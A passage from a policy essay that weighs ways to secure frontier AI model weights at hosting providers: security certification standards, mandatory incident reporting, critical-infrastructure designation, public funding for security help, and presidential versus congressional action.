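Delay may be the hardest objection to answer. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites for more than a decade, and some companies no longer found it relevant. FedRAMP approved cloud services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. Developers who urgently need chips might also try to get around a slow certification process. The government could shorten the wait by starting with RAND's SL3 controls and replacing them when NIST finishes its own.

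Mandatory incident reporting would be faster and cheaper. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A business leaders' group, the Leadership Now Project, also wants mandatory reports. To help with hosted weights, the rule would have to cover hosts and include thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone. But a company can report only what it notices, so a host with poor monitoring would have little to report. Leaked reports could also help attackers, which is one reason Illinois exempts incident reports from public records requests.

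The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the president to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, like energy or water. The sector proposed in its paper *The Invisible Backbone* includes data centers and the platforms that deliver models, so hosts would belong to it. One agency would take the lead, and companies would get a formal way to share warnings with the government and each other. The designation wouldn't force a host to improve its security. The group also asks Congress to let the executive branch set minimum requirements, which would do more to protect weights than the designation.

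Public money could pay for protection that companies wouldn't buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes more spending on security research. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers access to the government's penetration testers and staff vetting programs. Hosts would need the same access, since their technicians work near the servers that store the weights. Because the help would be voluntary, Mitch and colleagues expect the companies that choose to work with the government to benefit most. Subsidies for wealthy cloud companies could also pay for work they would have done anyway. It would make more sense to fund research that no single company will pay for, along with enough inspectors to enforce the rules.

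Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan may advance her bill without its Republican co-author. Her new version would override only less strict state laws, so Illinois could probably keep its audits. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) appeal to the president instead, arguing that the government must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility and not leave it to business decisions. A president can act faster than Congress, for example through the terms of federal contracts, but a successor can reverse those decisions just as quickly. A host planning a building to last for decades would have more reason to rely on a law.
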